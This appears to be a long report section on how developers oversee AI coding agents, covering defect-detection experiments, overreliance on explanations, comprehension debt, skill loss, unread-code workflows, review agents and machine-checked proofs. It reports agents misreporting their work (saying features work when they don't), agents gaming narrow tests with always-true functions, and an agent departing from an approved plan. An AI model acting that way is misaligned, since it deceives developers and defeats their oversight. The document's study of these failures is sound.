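Developers can also miss defects because the agent misreports its own work. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 real coding sessions and identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its actions. In 22.6% of these episodes, the agent had misreported its work, for example by saying that a feature worked when the developer could see that it didn't. That share grew between February 2025 and April 2026, even though corrections and objections became less common overall. These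 figures cover only the false claims that developers noticed and objected to, so the number they believed can't be determined from the logs.

### An experiment with planted defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether people notice silent defects. They first interviewed 12 regular AI users. Several said they had accepted output without much checking and realised this only later, when something failed. They then had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. All had at least basic Python skills, and most rated themselves intermediate.

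In each task, the agent wrote one function. Participants could read and edit it, run it on their own examples and ask the agent questions. The function also had to pass a pre-merge check, a set of hidden tests. Participants were warned in the instructions that this check covered only basic functionality. Each participant received two correct solutions, two with silent defects that passed the check, and two with visible failures that the check flagged with a comment about the problem. They saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the other three.

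Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39% (one task had no usable data). For 34 of the 43 defects they missed, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was similarly high whether or not they had fixed the defect, so a developer's confidence would be a poor guide to whether the code was right.

The 39% isn't an estimate of what happens at work. Four of the six tasks had a defect and participants had heard that the check was limited, which should have made them more suspicious than usual. But they had no stake in the code, and one said they put in less effort than they would have for something serious because the tasks "felt low stakes". The functions were also short, while a reviewer may have to search far more code in a real change.

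### How checking broke down in the billing task

One of the tasks was to add up each member's charges. Approved charges count towards the total, refunds reduce it and cancelled charges don't count. In the faulty version, the agent's code treated refunds like cancellations and ignored them. Some invented amounts show which tests would reveal this:

| Test | Correct total | Total from the faulty code | Reveals the defect? |
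|---|---|---|---|
| Approved charge of $50 | $50 | $50 | No |
| Approved charge of $50, cancelled charge of $30 | $50 | $50 | No |
| Approved charge of $50, refund of $50 | $0 | $50 | Yes |

A participant who ran the first two tests would have learned nothing about refunds. The second test looks careful because it covers one of the special cases in the requirements.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced what participants did in every silent-defect task. The 43 misses, across all six tasks, broke down as follows:

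- In 6 cases, the participant relied on the required check alone.
- In 23, they did only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" the code.
- In 5, they tested a plausible risk that had nothing to do with the defect, as the cancelled charge does here.
- In 5, they produced evidence of the defect but misread it. In the billing task, this could mean seeing $50 after a full refund and taking it as correct.
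- In 4, they recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it.

The most common problem was that participants didn't work out what could be wrong with the particular function they were checking, even though they went beyond the required check in 65 of the 71 tasks. One participant said of the supplied tests and the pre-merge check that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct." Another noticed that the supplied example didn't test a requirement to ignore letter case, wrote a test for it and saw the code fail.

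Billing was the easiest of the six tasks, with 9 of 12 participants fixing its defect. Only 1 of 12 fixed the defect in a task about merging overlapping class times. That code also merged back-to-back classes, so a class from 9 to 10 and another from 10 to 11 became one slot from 9 to 11. The billing requirements mentioned refunds, which probably suggested the right test, while participants had to think of the boundary case for class times themselves. The missing filter on the bookmark search is closer to the class-time defect if the request never mentions search.

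### What went with finding the defects

Participants with better Python skills fixed more silent defects. The rate was 17% for the six beginners, 39% for the 23 intermediate programmers and 57% for the seven advanced ones. These groups are small and participants rated their own skill, but the pattern makes sense because someone who has written similar code is more likely to know where it tends to go wrong. Participants who often gave coding agents long tasks were not detectably more thorough or successful than those who rarely did.

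Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. The longer time includes diagnosing and repairing the defect, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes of checking would have caught the rest. The billing task had the highest success rate but the shortest average time. Participants spent 62% of their time not typing when they succeeded, compared with 43% when they didn't, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart measurements didn't reliably distinguish success from failure.

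How thoroughly participants felt they had checked the code indicated whether they had fixed a defect better than their confidence did. The 16 participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves almost a point more thorough, on a five-point scale, for the one they fixed. However, they gave these ratings afterwards, and finding a bug may make someone feel more thorough.

The success rate rose from 10 of 36 in the first round to 18 of 35 in the second. Participants were no more likely to do extra checks in the second round, but their checks more often dealt with the task's requirements, and they interpreted the results better. Seeing their earlier results may have helped. One participant who had expected to pass all three tasks decided to check more carefully after learning that they had failed one. Practice with this kind of task could also explain the improvement.

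Visible failures seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. If this effect is real, one task with correct code is enough to make people relax, which is a concern when most of an agent's changes are fine. But the 1 of 11 comes from only six people, and the two groups faced different mixes of tasks. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, though with so few people it could easily shrink in a larger study. Overall, participants fixed 39% of silent defects before they had seen a visible failure and 40% after.

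### Reading the agent's tests instead of its code

Some researchers have proposed that developers review tests, or similar short statements of what the code should do, instead of the full code. This works only if developers can tell when a test is wrong. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) examined whether they can, in a study of 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a function's result doesn't meet a stated condition. Participants saw a correct function with an assertion written by a language model, and judged whether the assertion was right.

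Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about what guessing would achieve. They were equally confident about both. One function returned the items that two lists have in common, with no repeats. An incorrect assertion for it looked reasonable but failed when the first list contained the same item twice, and only 10% of the participants who saw it noticed. Participants took 97 seconds on average to accept an incorrect assertion and 123 seconds to reject one.

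Programming experience didn't predict accuracy here, but better programmers found more silent defects in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. The tasks could explain the difference, because finding a silent defect often meant thinking of an example that would reveal it and running it, which may depend more on experience than judging a single line by eye does. The studies are also small enough that the difference could be due to chance.

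The assertions came from GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, and newer models will probably write fewer incorrect ones. But developers would still have to recognise those that remain. These results suggest that reading an agent's tests is a poor substitute for running new ones.

### Explanations and acceptance

An agent's summary may also make developers more willing to accept its work, whether or not the work is right. Most of the evidence comes from outside programming. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) had 1,626 crowdworkers judge the tone of beer and book reviews or answer logic questions from a law school entrance test. Some worked alone, while the others received recommendations from an AI about as accurate as people. Some of those recommendations came with explanations, such as highlighted words or a written argument.

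Explanations generally made people more likely to follow the AI. This improved decisions when the AI was right but worsened them when it was wrong, so overall accuracy was no better than when people saw only the AI's answer and its stated confidence. On the book reviews, however, one type of explanation improved decisions when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on those reviews without help, and the researchers suggest participants had learned to rely on it less.

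*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect with answers from language models. The researchers gave 308 people difficult factual questions, each with a model's answer. Adding an explanation raised agreement with correct answers from 67% to 78% and with wrong answers from 78% to 83%. The researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people get wrong, which is why agreement with wrong answers was high even without an explanation. Explanations also made people much less likely to want to ask a follow-up question, even when the answer was wrong.

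These results only partly apply to coding agents. The participants were mostly judging things they couldn't easily test, whereas a developer can run the code. The summary may also help a developer who knows the application find mistakes, for example when its list of changed pages leaves out the search page. But a developer working in an unfamiliar language or on a colleague's code is more like someone answering a trivia question, and is probably more easily persuaded by a fluent explanation of why everything works.

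*Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (Li, Treude and Turel, 2025) found that comments in AI-written code affected how much of it 173 programmers adopted, regardless of their expertise. Kaufman and colleagues also added comments describing some of the assertions. Even accurate comments didn't help participants judge whether an assertion was right. When a comment left out one of the assertion's conditions, participants were less accurate than with a complete comment and more confident than with no comment. This result is the most relevant to agent summaries, because any short summary of a large change has to leave things out.

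In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) had 34 people review small code changes with an AI's advice to accept or reject each one. Participants trusted the AI most when they saw its reasons along with detailed notes on specific lines, but they followed its advice most often, 89% of the time, when they saw the reasons without the notes. The detailed notes may have prompted people to question the advice. However, a shuffling error matched the code changes unevenly with the types of explanation, so differences between the changes could also explain the results.

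None of these experiments tested the summaries that agents write after finishing a change. Together, they suggest that a summary will probably raise acceptance most where the developer is least able to check it, but they can't show by how much.

Kim and colleagues found that people were less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself (70% agreed, compared with 83% for consistent explanations). Links to sources also reduced agreement with wrong answers that had no explanation, from 78% to 68%, even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked one. A coding agent could similarly link each claim to the test run or lines of code behind it. Those links would help with claims the agent got wrong, but not with the search page if the summary never mentions it.

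## What developers understand of code they did not write

A developer could catch every defect in the bookmark feature and still struggle to change it six months later. To change it well, they need to know how the code works and why someone designed it that way. The computer scientist Peter Naur described this kind of knowledge in his 1985 essay "Programming as Theory Building".

### Naur's account of understanding a program

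Naur argued that what programmers mainly build is a theory of the program, and that the code and documentation are by-products. He borrowed the word from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom a person with a theory can do something intelligently and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. For a programmer, this meant three abilities:

1. explaining how the program relates to the part of the world it deals with
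2. explaining why each part of the program is the way it is
3. seeing how to change the program well when someone asks for something new

Someone with the theory of the bookmark application would know that people delete bookmarks by accident and want them back, and would know why the developer stored a deletion time instead of moving deleted bookmarks to a separate table. If the company later decided to erase bookmarks thirty days after deletion, that person would see at once that the stored time makes this easy.

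Naur's main example was a compiler that a second group wanted to extend. They had the full code, the documentation and the original programmers' advice, but in several cases they still overlooked what the design already offered and proposed patches that would have spoiled it. The original programmers spotted the problem immediately and found simple solutions within the existing structure. Naur concluded that documents can't carry the whole theory, and that newcomers have to learn it by working with people who already have it. He considered a program dead once those people leave, even if it still runs. The example can't prove that documents are insufficient, since the second group may have been less skilled.

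On this account, developers understand code by knowing the decisions in it, which they can do without having typed it. A few observations in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* fit this. Participants who had written the critical code themselves went straight to the right file. Two others had typed almost none of their code but were just as fast, because their team's standing instructions had forced the agent to use structures they already knew. By contrast, one developer had submitted mostly AI-written code in their first month at a job and "couldn't answer why the code was structured that way" when a reviewer asked.

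Someone can also have the first of Naur's abilities without the second. The operator of the healthcare platform that Ferris and Bonilla studied knew what the practice needed and could judge a page by trying it. But she could not see for herself whether a backup was usable, and several of the automated checks she relied on turned out not to verify this.

### Comprehension debt and cognitive debt

Both terms extend a metaphor from 1992, when the programmer Ward Cunningham compared shipping immature code to borrowing money. The team moves faster at first but works more slowly later. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) traces how researchers have since applied the metaphor to developers' understanding of code.

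In a study of 54 people writing essays, Kosmyna and colleagues introduced the term "cognitive debt" for an effect of AI use on a person's thinking. Participants who used ChatGPT showed the weakest connectivity in recordings of brain activity and felt the least ownership of their essays. Storey, a software engineering researcher, instead uses the term for a team's loss of shared understanding of its software system.

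Oertel and colleagues cite Ahmad for the term "comprehension debt". Ahmad studied 621 student diaries and identified habits that build up this debt, such as accepting code as a black box. Osmani (2026), in *Comprehension Debt*, defines it as the growing gap between how much code a system contains and how much of it anyone genuinely understands. He treats the two terms as synonyms.

Tavantzis and colleagues instead define the debt by comparing the understanding a team has with the understanding its current or future work requires. Under Osmani's definition, the 83 bookmark filters that one agent scattered across an application are a debt as soon as nobody understands them, but under this one they are a debt only if someone will need to understand them. This definition is closer to what a team cares about but harder to measure, because nobody knows in advance which code will have to change.

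Discussions of these debts can treat three different losses as one: knowledge of a particular codebase, general programming skill, and the ability to review code. An expert who delegates a feature may know little about it but hasn't forgotten how to program, while a beginner who delegates everything may never learn how to program.

### Knowledge of the codebase

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. Half used an agent that edited their files directly. The others used a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write most of the game themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1.

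The students then answered 12 questions about their own code, seeing only the snippets that the questions included. After that, they had 20 minutes to add features such as a reset button, and both groups could use only the chatbot. The researchers did not mention the questions or the second task beforehand.

Students with the agent finished the first version faster and met more of its requirements. They knew less about the code, however:

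| Question about the student's own code | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which names of functions and other elements appear in it? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is the purpose of this snippet? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this snippet changed? | 74% | 75% |

The widest gap was in how well participants recognised their own snippets, which mostly measures memory because both snippets did the same thing. The questions about purpose come closer to measuring understanding in Naur's sense. Balepur and colleagues detected no difference in how well participants predicted the effect of a change, but they suspect those questions were too easy. No question covered why the code used one design and not another.

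On the second task, the agent users' lead shrank to about four percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. Two effects may have cancelled out. In a statistical model, starting from more complete code raised the agent users' scores by about 18 points, while weaker comprehension lowered them by about 20. This explanation is less certain than the comprehension gap, because the researchers assigned the tools at random but could not assign how well each student understood the code. The chatbot users had also already practised with the tool that everyone used in the second task, while the agent users had only a five-minute warm-up.

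Agent users who accepted changes one file at a time averaged 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for those who let changes through automatically. The first group also knew more about web programming to begin with, so reviewing may not explain all of the difference. That group still scored below the average chatbot user. The study did not include plan mode, so it can't show whether discussing a plan first would have helped.

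With the agent, less knowledgeable students submitted code as accurate as that of more knowledgeable students but understood it less well. A colleague who saw only the finished change would have trouble telling whether the person who submitted it could explain it. Students who rated their understanding higher also tended to score higher, so they had some sense of how well they understood the code.

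These results compare an agent with a chatbot that would not do the work, and companies don't usually choose between those two. They also don't show how well students would have done on the second task with the agent still available, as it usually would be at work.

Oertel and colleagues tested a more ordinary chat assistant with 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each person wrote one short Java method alone and another with the help of a chat model, without knowing that they would be tested on how well they understood the code. The researchers then planted errors in both methods and asked the participants to find them. On average, people found 11% more errors in the code they had written themselves and found them 20% faster. Those who relied heavily on the chat and engaged little with the task understood significantly less.

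Pipeline Mag's *The AI Comprehension Gap Tracks Presence, Not Authorship* (2026), an AI-written article about the experiment, reports that participants took about 14.5 minutes to program with the chat and 24.7 minutes without it. They took an estimated 41.6 seconds to find each error in chat-built code and 32.5 seconds in code they wrote themselves. For a single short method, the roughly ten minutes saved on programming outweigh the extra nine seconds or so per error. In a large application, where one method depends on many others, the extra time spent finding errors could be much greater.

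*Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025), an earlier comparison of an agent with a coding assistant, asked developers about their understanding but didn't test it. Twenty students worked on realistic tasks for 40 minutes with the assistant, GitHub Copilot, and 40 minutes with the agent, OpenHands. All of them used Copilot every week, and none had used an agent before. They completed 60% of tasks correctly with the agent and 25% with Copilot. On the tasks they got right, the agent halved the time they spent, from 25.1 to 12.5 minutes.

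But 55% said they understood Copilot's output better than the agent's, a result just short of statistical significance. One student did not expect ten new files of more than 1,000 lines each and asked the agent whether the code could have been simpler. Others said the agent's work seemed hidden or hard to control. This may be partly because they were unfamiliar with agents. Some would probably have understood more after a few weeks of practice, or less if they had stopped looking at the code.

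Oertel and colleagues also mention two smaller experiments with less negative results. Qiao and colleagues found that Copilot helped 15 people complete tasks in an existing codebase but didn't improve their understanding of it. Alakmeh and colleagues found no major difference in comprehension between working with and without AI among 21 people, but those whose work was mostly steered by the AI struggled with comprehension. Together with the results on how people used the agent or chat, these findings suggest that AI assistance reduces understanding mainly when developers rely on it for the reasoning as well as for writing the code.

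### General programming skill

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether developers learn less when AI helps them. The trial, part of an Anthropic research programme, used a chat assistant, not a coding agent. It included 52 developers who regularly used Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. More than half had been coding for at least seven years.

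A randomly chosen half of the developers received an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a full solution on request. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, then took a quiz without AI. Developers with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those without it. The assistant group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

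The gap was largest on debugging questions and smallest on code-reading questions. Shen and Tamkin suggest that the developers without AI made more errors and learned from fixing them. A student in the experiment by Chen and colleagues similarly said that Copilot's "bad code and errors" helped them understand what had changed.

Scores varied widely with how developers used the assistant. The four who had it write all the code averaged 39%, while the seven who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%. These groups are very small, and the developers chose how to work, so those who asked about concepts may have been more interested in learning from the start.

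Anthropic expects coding agents to have a larger effect than the assistant in the trial did. Anthropic sells a coding agent, so this prediction goes against its commercial interest, but the trial can't confirm it. The trial also measured how well people learned something new, not whether they lost existing skills. Participants took the quiz minutes after coding, so the results can't show whether the difference would last.

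Longer studies have more mixed results. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest site with no enforced restriction on AI, from 2018 to 2025. It looked for a pattern in their practice records that it links to AI use. Stronger signs of this pattern were associated with slower skill growth among most users, but not among those on the rosters of two elite contests. Among recent users who reached one of these contests, those who shifted more towards the pattern tended to perform better without AI.

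The paper's explanation is that some people use AI instead of practising and others use it to practise more. That is plausible, but people on the elite rosters differ from other users in many ways, and solving contest problems is only a small part of professional programming.

*AI-coding tools could be breaking the junior engineer pipeline* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports a University of New South Wales study in which students using AI scored higher but retained less. This does not establish that working developers are becoming less skilled. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that controlled studies can measure learning, but only on a small scale. Data from AI products cover far more people but don't show what they have learned.

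### The ability to review code

There is even less evidence about reviewing. Shen and Tamkin chose debugging and code-reading questions partly because people need these skills to supervise AI. Their results suggest that developers who learn a library with an AI assistant will be worse at finding errors in code that uses it, at least at first. The results don't show that experienced reviewers get worse.

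Yu and colleagues found that the GitHub reviewers they followed became more approving of agent-written changes, but they didn't measure how many defects the reviewers missed. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment with planted defects, people who often gave agents long tasks were no worse at finding silent defects than those who rarely did. With only 36 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

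The main reason to expect developers' skills to decline is lack of practice, which Bainbridge thought would erode plant operators' skills. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), programmers reported that when they worked with AI, they reviewed fewer of their colleagues' pull requests and received less feedback on their own code. These are self-reports, and developers who read an agent's changes all day also get practice at reviewing. Whether that practice is as useful as reviewing colleagues' code probably depends on how closely they read and whether they later find out what they missed.

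Of the three losses, researchers have measured lost knowledge of the codebase most directly, but over a few hours at most. They have measured the learning of new skills minutes after a task and, less directly, over several years on a contest site. None of these studies followed the same reviewers for months and counted the defects they caught.

### What engineering leaders report

Company surveys cover real workplaces but rely on managers' impressions. The debugging company Undo commissioned one of the most relevant, published in October 2026. The research firm Coleman Parkes carried it out, according to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026).

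In *AI code causes real world production outages*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports on a survey of 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and UK companies, conducted in July and August 2026. The leaders said that 35% of AI-generated code reaches production (the live system customers use) before the team fully understands it. They also said their engineers spend an average of 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 hours producing code. Of the leaders surveyed, 81% said they had seen an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months.

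Undo sells tools for these problems. The 35% is also hard to interpret, because a senior leader has no good way of knowing how much of the code an engineer understood, and "fully" is a high standard. Stokel-Walker gives no comparable figure for human-written code, and many teams would probably admit that they didn't fully understand all of that either. The survey also can't show that poor understanding causes the long hours of debugging, although Stokel-Walker presents it as the main reason. The companies work on complex, critical systems, which probably took a lot of time to debug before AI.

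For *The State of AI-Native Engineering in 2026* (2026), Augment Code, which sells coding tools, surveyed 219 engineering leaders. It reports that their most common concern was comprehension of the codebase, which 55% called a top worry. The two surveys show that many leaders are worried, but not how much less their engineers understand than before.

Developers' own survey answers are better evidence on this point. Half of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand.

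### Code written by colleagues

One reply is that developers have always worked on other people's code. Engineers join companies with millions of lines of existing code, whose authors may have left years ago, and still manage to fix and extend it. If they can take over a colleague's feature, they should be able to take over an agent's.

The experiment by Oertel and colleagues supports part of this. It included a third piece of code, which participants had neither written nor seen before. According to Pipeline Mag, they found 66.9% of the planted errors in that code, 80% in the code they had built with the chat and 88.5% in the code they had written alone. So they understood the chat-built code less well than their own, but considerably better than the unfamiliar code. Writing prompts, trying out answers and combining them seems to have taught them a good deal about the code.

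A developer who delegates a whole feature does less of this. Pipeline Mag also cites a study of 11 students working on their own projects, which found that agent users read code in 29% of their exchanges with the tool, compared with 73% for users of a chat assistant. The study didn't measure comprehension, but if reading code keeps developers familiar with it, agent users may know their own feature about as well as they would know one written by a stranger.

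That would be a limited problem, since people found two-thirds of the errors even in unfamiliar code. But in an ordinary team, whoever wrote the code usually understood it at the time, and a newcomer can ask them about it. Naur thought a program's theory survives through this contact. When an agent writes a feature and nobody studies it, the team may start with no one who understands the code, a situation that used to arise only after the original programmers had left.

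### Asking an agent to explain the code

The other part of the reply is that developers no longer need the original author, because an agent can read the code and answer questions whenever someone needs to change it. The agent is still available after the author leaves the company, can answer repeated questions, and can search a large codebase much faster than a person. One student in Chen and colleagues' experiment added a feature to matplotlib, a large plotting library, without knowing its structure, and said the agent let them understand the task while doing it.

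Evidence is mixed on whether such explanations lead to understanding. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, two developers who had the assistant write the code and then asked questions about it averaged 86% on the quiz, the highest score of any group. Three others who asked for explanations along with the code averaged 68%. But in the experiment by Balepur and colleagues, the six students who asked the agent to explain the code averaged only 64% on comprehension, slightly below those who pasted in the task's requirements. Those six may have asked because they were already confused, and all of these groups are too small to support a firm conclusion.

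Developers can answer some kinds of questions about code by having an agent search it. For example, if the company wants to erase deleted bookmarks after thirty days, a developer can ask the agent where the application uses the deletion time, then check the answer against the code. Questions like this probably cover much of what people need to know for everyday changes.

It can be harder to find out why the code is the way it is. An agent could explain from the code how the 83 scattered bookmark filters work, but the code would not show that the developer had asked for one shared layer instead. The agent might describe the filters as a deliberate choice, and a newcomer would have little reason to doubt it. If the team had kept the approved plan with the code, the agent could compare the two and find the mismatch, but only if someone thought to ask.

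## The case for not reading every line

Much generated code already goes unread because there is too much of it. Some engineers now argue that leaving code unread can also be a sound decision, as long as other checks replace reading. In *The Code Nobody Reads*, Osmani (2026) withdraws his advice from two years earlier to review every line an agent generates. He still wants every change to get some review and a person to own the decision to ship it. But he no longer thinks careful human reading is the only way to review a change, or always the best one. He adds that he isn't neutral, since he helps build a tool that writes code.

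The argument looks strongest when compared with how people actually read code. Participants in the experiment with planted defects fixed only 39% of the silent ones, even in short functions. Reading everything also limits the time available for important changes. A developer who divides four hours equally among 20 changes spends 12 minutes on each, whether it adjusts a font or a payment. If automated checks can handle 15 of them, the developer can spend 48 minutes on each of the other five. Osmani suspects that code that fails in production often looks fine in the diff. If so, running it would reveal more than another hour of reading.

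He expects every industry to stop reading most of its code line by line once it has another good reason to trust that code. In his view, how soon this happens depends on how hard it is to check code that nobody has read and to undo failures that the checks miss. In a hypothetical example, a 500-line change takes two hours to read, 5% of such changes still contain a serious defect after the automated checks, and a reader catches half of those defects. Reading 40 changes would therefore take 80 hours and prevent one failure on average. That time would be well spent if the failure would permanently erase customers' bookmarks, but not if it would be a faulty bookmark search that someone could fix in an afternoon.

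This calculation leaves out what people learn by reading the code, and it depends on a defect rate that a team may not know. Osmani lets the person who approves the merge decide whether a change needs a careful reading, whether the tooling is good enough and how sensitive that part of the system is. But recognising the sensitive parts of a system takes some knowledge of it, and people gradually lose that knowledge when they stop reading the code.

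An owner can also approve changes out of habit. Osmani mentions a post, seen by more than eight million people, in which an engineer two weeks into a job described spending all day approving code that nobody read. Osmani thinks this happens when a company stops reading code before it has built anything to replace that review.

### Teams that leave most code unread

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that built an internal product without writing any code by hand. Three engineers started in late August 2025. Five months later they had merged about 1,500 pull requests, and the repository held around a million lines, including tests, documentation and internal tools. Reading those lines once at 200 to 400 lines an hour would take 2,500 to 5,000 hours. Three full-time engineers work about 2,400 hours in five months, so the original team could not have read it all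 even if they had done nothing else.

People on the team may review pull requests but don't have to. Codex reviews its own changes, asks other agents to review them and revises until they all approve. It can also start the application, operate it in a browser and search its logs.

Automated rules protect the structure of the code. Each part of the application has a fixed set of layers, and the rules allow code in one layer to depend only on certain others. A similar rule in Karakeep, a bookmark application, could require every page to fetch bookmarks through one shared module. It would have rejected the separate filters that an agent added across the application after promising a shared layer, without anyone having to find them by reading the diff.

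The team accepts some mistakes in exchange for speed, and few of its checks can block a merge, because "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". Lopopolo says this would be irresponsible for a team that produced less code. The approach also suits a product whose users are mostly colleagues. Codex copied poor patterns as readily as good ones, and for a time the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop". They then wrote down their preferences as rules, and background agents now look for violations and propose small fixes. Lopopolo doesn't yet know whether the design will stay coherent over several years.

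StrongDM, which sells software for controlling access to computer systems, goes further with a rule that people must neither write nor review code, set out by McCarthy (2026) in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*. The programmer Willison (2026) places the company's three-person team at the "Dark Factory" level of AI adoption, Dan Shapiro's term for work in which no human even looks at the code.

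The team first relied on tests, but its agents learned to pass narrow ones with shortcuts, such as a function that always returns "true". It now uses scenarios, each of which describes a user's task from start to finish. The team often stores them outside the codebase, where the coding agent can't change them. A language model judges the results, and the team measures what share of all observed runs would probably satisfy the user. The team built working copies of six outside services, including Slack and Jira, so that it could run thousands of scenarios an hour.

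The satisfaction score depends on which scenarios exist, so it can be high despite the faulty search if none of them searches for a bookmark after deleting it. An error in the copy of Slack could also hide an error in the code that uses it. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* raises a problem of responsibility, because existing legal frameworks assume that somebody looked at the work, but no person reviewed the code, wrote the test or built the copy. Osmani's rule that a person must own each decision would settle who is responsible, but not whether that person could have known about the fault.

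Other teams divide the work by risk. Willison reports that Anthropic's Claude Code team still reviews critical changes by hand but increasingly relies on automated review for the "outer layers" of the product. In a post Willison quotes, Osmani and two co-authors say that asking "did a human read the code?" is an imprecise proxy for asking what could go wrong and which check should catch it. A commentary on Lopopolo's post, *Harness Engineering*, similarly argues that a good harness should direct human input to where it matters most and need not eliminate it.

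### Tests and reviewing agents

A test can run on every later change, long after a human reader would have forgotten the code. But it checks only what someone thought to specify, and an agent's tests can share the mistakes in its code. To partly address this, the operator of the healthcare platform that Ferris and Bonilla studied had specific failures recreated on purpose to see whether the matching tests failed. For the bookmark request, this would mean removing the filter from the main page and confirming that a test fails. That would show that the test works, but it wouldn't reveal a missing test for the search.

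Review agents can look for problems that no test covers. Anthropic's *Code Review* describes several specialised agents that examine a pull request against the whole codebase and comment on the lines where they find problems. They neither approve nor block the change. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) says the company runs this system on nearly every pull request. The company's code output per engineer had tripled in a year, and developers were skimming many pull requests.

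Osmani reports that since Anthropic introduced automated review, the share of pull requests that receive substantive comments has risen from 16% to 54%. Engineers mark less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. These figures suggest that the agents are more thorough than busy colleagues and raise few false alarms, but a reviewer could do well on both measures and still miss many defects.

In a retrospective analysis, Anthropic found that automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. All of those bugs had passed the checks in place at the time, so catching a third would have been a real gain, though the rest would still have reached users.

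Some of those misses could come from blind spots that the writing and reviewing agents share. On the healthcare platform, the agents that reviewed each change belonged to the same model family as the one that wrote it. A reviewing agent also can't apply a rule it hasn't been given. Lopopolo's team therefore moves decisions from chat threads and shared documents into the repository, because neither agent can follow a decision that exists only in an engineer's head.

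Human reviewers also did more than find bugs. Osmani cites a 2013 Microsoft study in which developers named finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code. Yet only 14% of the 570 comments the researchers classified were about defects. In the rest, reviewers taught colleagues, shared context, suggested better approaches or upheld the team's norms. An agent can suggest a better approach too, but its comments don't spread knowledge through the team unless people read them.

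### Staged release and monitoring

In a staged release, a team gives a change to a small group first and extends it to everyone if nothing goes wrong. Real users try things that neither the tests nor the reviewers anticipated, and a fault reaches fewer people than it would in a full release. According to Willison, the Claude Code team releases features to Anthropic's employees first and ships only those that employees keep using.

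But continued use measures whether people like a feature, and they may like the restore button even though deleted bookmarks still turn up in search results. Some faults also appear only after the trial ends. If a feature erases deleted bookmarks after thirty days and the trial runs for a week, an error in the erasing wouldn't appear until everyone has the feature. And if the erasing can't be undone, even the small trial group loses its data.

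Conffab's *Code Review Is Not About Catching Bugs* (2026) recounts an argument by Charity Majors, the chief technology officer of the monitoring company Honeycomb, that developers don't know whether code works until it is running with enough instruments to show what it is doing. This is a strong argument for monitoring code after release rather than relying on the diff, because some faults depend on real data or heavy traffic. But a fault has usually affected someone by the time monitoring detects it. Monitoring the usual signals, such as crashes and slow pages, would also miss the faulty bookmark search, which returns results promptly and without an error. To catch that fault, someone would have to set up a check for deleted bookmarks in search results, and anyone who thought of that could have written a test before the release.

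### What a machine-checked proof covers

A proof can rule out a type of failure for every input, while a test checks only some. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs used to take experts years.

The project started from fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Anthropic turned the expected outcome of each existing test into a precise statement about the compiled program. Claude wrote a proof of the statement, and the core of a program called Rocq checked every step. For 239 entry points into the libraries, the proofs establish that the program exits normally,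 with no crash, memory error or failed assertion, on any input under 64 MB.

The proofs are far too long to read. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), they run to about 180 million lines, or some 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Nobody has to read them, because Rocq would reject a faulty step. The work also turned up hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, and Claude prepared fixes for them.

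People still have to examine the proofs' assumptions and the statement being proved. These proofs assume a program that does one thing at a time, on a model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system, with a fixed amount of memory. They don't rule out other bugs in the libraries. An image library that displayed every picture upside down could satisfy the same statement if it never crashed.

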